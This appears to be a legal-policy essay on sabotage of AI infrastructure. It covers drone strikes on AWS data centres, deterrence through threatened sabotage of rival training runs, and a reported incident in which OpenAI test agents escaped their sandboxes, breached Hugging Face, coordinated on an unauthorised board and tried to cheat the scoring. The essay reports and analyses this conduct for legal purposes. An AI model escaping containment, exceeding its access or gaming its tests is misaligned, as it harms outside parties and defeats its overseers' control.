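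Better detection should also allow shorter sentences. Becker links improvements in police technology to the long decline in the severity of punishments, since a state that catches more offenders has less need to punish each one harshly. Good records also protect honest staff. Stigler warns that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence, because obeying the law no longer keeps a person out of prison. Training runs fail so often that an engineer could easily be suspected of sabotage after an ordinary mistake, and a log he couldn't have altered may be his best defence.

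## Attacks by foreign states and by AI agents

Good records can expose an employee who would otherwise escape punishment, but they don't help bring a foreign drone crew before a court. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the records may show only that no person intended it to do so.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On Sunday 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. American and Israeli air strikes on Iran had begun the day before and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and some water damage from firefighting.

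AWS divides each region into at least three zones, with separate buildings and power, so that one can fail without stopping the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the UAE region lost two of its three zones, which is more than the design allows for. Several large banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem had problems. But the Associated Press's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes the disruption as local and limited, whereas earlier AWS software faults caused outages around the world.

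The damage lasted much longer than a software fault would. The sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported permanent losses of customer data in both countries. None of these reports mentions a training run or a safety test.

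### When a data centre is a lawful target

The first question in international law is whether a state may use force at all. The United Nations Charter forbids it, except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. Iran could claim self-defence against the United States and Israel, but its drones landed in the UAE and Bahrain. It would have to show that those countries had taken part in the attack on Iran, for example by letting the attackers use their territory, and hosting an American company's servers would not be enough.

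Separate rules govern how each side may fight, regardless of who started the conflict. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, armed forces may attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Iran and the United States never ratified the protocol, but this rule binds them as customary law.

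Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there. AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that more sensitive government work stays in US-only facilities, but that the strikes might have affected contractors' data and other non-operational data. The Bahrain site was probably a military objective if it was helping to direct air strikes, but probably not if it held only data such as a contractor's payroll. The reported justification doesn't cover the two sites in the UAE, so those strikes look harder to defend.

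A data centre that serves both an army and a bank can be a military objective because the army uses it. The attacker may not strike if he expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. He must also take feasible precautions, such as hitting one hall instead of the whole site. Cloud computing makes both duties difficult, because software can move a customer's work between halls within minutes and the attacker may not know where it is. The law is also unsettled on whether lost data counts as civilian damage. Many lawyers count only physical damage and injury, while the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that essential civilian data needs protection too.

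Under the law of armed conflict, unlike arson law, the legality of an attack depends on what the computers were doing. A cluster training a targeting model could be a lawful target, while one training a shopping assistant would normally be protected. The United States takes a wider view than most countries and accepts attacks on industries that sustain an enemy's war effort. An enemy could use the same argument to justify attacking American data centres that earn a great deal of money or do general research.

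### What remains for criminal law

Soldiers who follow the laws of war are immune from prosecution for fighting. A drone crew that deliberately attacked a civilian data centre would be committing a war crime, but someone would have to capture the crew to punish them. The International Criminal Court has limited jurisdiction here because Iran, the UAE and Bahrain have not joined it.

Criminal law is more useful against human agents who carry out sabotage in person. In 1942 eight German saboteurs landed in the United States with explosives to attack aluminium works and power plants. They had taken off their uniforms, so the Supreme Court let a military commission try them as unlawful combatants. The government executed six and spared the two who had helped the FBI.

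States now often hire local people instead. Dylan Earl organised an arson attack for Russia's Wagner Group on a London warehouse holding satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. He pleaded guilty to aggravated arson and to preparing acts under section 18 of the National Security Act, and in 2025 a British court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. Recruits like him live where the police can arrest them and often work for money, so the threat of prison might deter them. Offering recruits a much shorter sentence for naming their recruiter before the attack would probably do more good than adding a few years to the maximum sentence.

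Prosecutors can also indict people abroad. In 2016 the United States charged seven Iranians over attacks on banks' websites, and accused one of getting into the controls of a small dam in New York State. None appears to have stood trial. Such an indictment publicly names the suspects and makes foreign travel risky for them, but a longer maximum sentence adds nothing if they stay at home. Sanctions can freeze an organisation's assets and cut off its suppliers. But the United States had already listed Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation in 2019, which left few new sanctions to threaten. That listing allows prosecutors to seek up to 20 years in prison for anyone who knowingly helps the organisation, including a data-centre employee who sends it a floor plan.

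### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. The paper argues that a state with far more capable AI than any other could dominate the rest, or could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, so its rivals must act before then. They can stop the project because data centres are large and vulnerable, and a state that knows its project can be stopped has less reason to seek dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

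*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of escalating responses to a rival's AI project. A state would begin by spying, then secretly degrade its rival's training runs, then openly hack the power or cooling of its data centres, and finally bomb them. The paper recommends that governments tell each other in advance what these steps are, and that they build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

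The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways. Radar can detect a missile launch, but satellite images can't show whether a data centre is being used to train a dangerous model or to serve customers. A state could therefore strike over an ordinary training run or miss the one it feared. Nuclear deterrence also relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas this policy may require a state to strike first, perhaps against a nuclear power that will retaliate. A rival may doubt that any state would take that risk over a training run.

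Sabotage may also cause only a delay. In the Gulf, most AWS customers were running again elsewhere while the damaged sites stayed offline for months. A training cluster is harder to replace than a web service, but a developer with copies of its checkpoints elsewhere would still have most of the model. Silent corruption might delay a project for longer. But if it also affected the safety tests, it could lead the rival to release a dangerous model, which is one of the outcomes the policy is meant to prevent.

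Supporters can answer that states will sabotage each other anyway, so known rules might be safer than no rules. For example, the Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings.

The calls in 2026 for a declared US deterrence policy rest on a similar argument. If the United States stated which attacks on its AI sites it would respond to, and roughly how, an enemy would be less likely to misjudge the response. But an enemy could use a precise threshold to work out how much it can do without triggering that response, and it may not believe a vague one. The government would also have to carry out its threat or lose credibility.

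### One act, two legal treatments

A government that adopted this policy would be threatening foreign clusters with acts that it punishes with prison at home. American law partly resolves this inconsistency. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised work by US law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so an official who corrupts a foreign training run under proper orders doesn't break the Act. The exemption doesn't cover a Chinese official who does the same to an American run, and each country would treat the other's saboteurs as criminals.

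States have long treated spying this way, and it involves no contradiction in domestic law. International law is a bigger obstacle. Bombing a foreign data centre in peacetime would breach the ban on force unless self-defence justified it, and a rival's training run is not an armed attack. Secretly corrupting the run without causing physical damage is less clearly a use of force, though it may still violate the other state's sovereignty.

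The policy also weakens the moral case against private saboteurs. An activist on trial could argue that his own government regards stopping a dangerous training run as legitimate. The court would reject this defence because he had no authority to act, but a jury or the public might find it persuasive. A government that wants to reserve the threat of sabotage for itself has good reason to punish private attacks consistently and, since it plans sabotage too, to avoid calling all sabotage of AI terrorism.

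### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps, inside sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped the sandboxes and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, and the monitors that read agents' written reasoning weren't running.

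The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 agent transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could cheat. OpenAI found that many agents already had the answer they needed and were trying to satisfy a check that its version of the scorer didn't contain.

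The intrusion lasted for days. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Schneier (2026) suggests in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If the target had been a rival state's training cluster, that state could have mistaken a runaway test for deliberate sabotage and retaliated within those four days.

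Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to limit their investigation to 7 to 13 July. The two groups didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, which would be central to any case about the company's liability.

### Who could be guilty

An AI agent can't be a defendant. The law doesn't treat it as a person, and it has no money or freedom to lose. Someone who orders an agent to erase a competitor's checkpoints is as guilty as if he had typed the commands himself. The case is harder to prosecute if he only tells the agent to make sure the competitor launches late, and the agent chooses sabotage, because the prosecutor would have to prove what the defendant expected the agent to do. Just Security explains that most ordinary American offences require the defendant to have known the facts that made his conduct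 criminal.

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that prosecutors could use the offence of recklessly causing damage, since OpenAI had tested a capable hacking model with reduced safeguards and a link to the outside world. But that offence also requires intentional unauthorised access, and OpenAI's staff had meant to keep the agents contained.

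Schneier asks how this differs from the Morris worm, a student's experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988 and crashed thousands of machines. A federal appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction in 1991, although he hadn't intended the damage. The difference is that Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers. Cohen and colleagues also cite a claim against Porsche over a software update that caused unintended damage, but Porsche sent that update to the cars on purpose.

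Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) describes a newer ruling that when a person uses an AI tool to navigate a website, the person, not the tool, accesses it. The ruling helps connect an agent's acts to a human who directed them, but it doesn't establish intent when no human intended the acts. It also depended partly on how the tool was built.

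OpenAI's knowledge could matter more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. By OpenAI's account, one team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp its significance. If an executive had known that the agents would probably get out again and had deliberately avoided checking, a court could treat that as knowledge, but an organisation that merely failed to pass a warning along is in a different legal position.

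Prosecuting the company instead of its staff doesn't solve the problem. An American company is criminally liable for an employee's crime if it was committed in the course of work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Some courts have combined what different employees knew, but they have been much less willing to combine the thoughts of several innocent people to find criminal intent.

### Negligence and the missing plaintiff

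Negligence fits the facts better because it doesn't require anyone to have intended the intrusion. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), civil cases will probably depend on whether the developer took proper precautions against foreseeable harm, and foreseeability becomes easier to show as such incidents multiply. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is less helpful. Cohen and colleagues see its civil claim as a possible route, but the claimant must prove a violation of the Act, which excludes claims for negligently designed software.

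Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, also chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that his company of 200 people had neither the money nor the time, according to La Télé's *Une ONG poursuit OpenAI après le piratage de Hugging Face* (2026). A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued in September under a Californian law on computer intrusion. The non-profit was not a victim of the attack and argues that it had spent resources warning about OpenAI's conduct, so it may struggle to show that it is entitled to sue. OpenAI says the case has no merit, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

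### The official inquiries

Public authorities have the resources that Hugging Face lacked. In August Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer-protection law, and Reuters' *L'Alabama ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI après le piratage de Hugging Face* describes a letter in which a group of states demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it could control them. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, puts the number of states at 15. Clough's (2026) *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a US Senate subcommittee sent Sam Altman questions on 9 September.

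The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that in October the FTC sent OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each, then required Anthropic executives to testify. The FTC had announced no formal action by early November. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. OpenAI describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". Both could be partly right, since people set the hacking task without choosing Hugging Face as the target.

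California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). He wants a court to order better safeguards. He also wants it to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he is suing over (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

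Arizona has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, but it concerns AI agents that apparently got into banks. 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки* reports that the investigation won't necessarily lead to charges. By late November, no criminal charges over the Hugging Face incident had become public, and no court had ruled on whether OpenAI was liable.

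### Penalties and duties for developers

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Counting 80 incidents as one violation each would give a penalty of $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed would raise it to about $44 million per defendant. A statute written for this purpose should define a violation, or base the fine on turnover as the European rules do.

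As with data-centre operators, the fines shouldn't discourage developers from looking for incidents. California alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 of its incidents public. Anthropic didn't find out that its models had entered three organisations' systems until it reviewed old test records, and Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three hadn't noticed. If outsiders likewise detect one intrusion in three, and a developer pays $3 million for each incident it reports, then by Becker's reasoning the fine for an unreported incident has to exceed $9 million for reporting to be cheaper. Three cases are far too few to establish the real ratio, but the fine for concealment clearly has to be several times the fine for a reported incident.

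The most useful duties would apply before anything goes wrong. OpenAI now requires staff to monitor agents' reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to its more capable models. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. California alleges that on 20 September, after the first improvements, OpenAI detected another escape within minutes but let the training run continue for two more hours.

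A legislature could require any test of hacking ability to be isolated from the internet and monitored, with a named person who has the power to stop it, records that the agents can't alter, and prompt warnings to anyone whose computers they reach. It could then criminalise starting or continuing a test while knowing that a required control was missing. The prosecutor would have to prove that the manager knew about the missing control, but not that anyone intended to attack a stranger's computers. If agents escaped even though the manager had installed the controls, he would not be guilty, though his company might have to pay for the damage.
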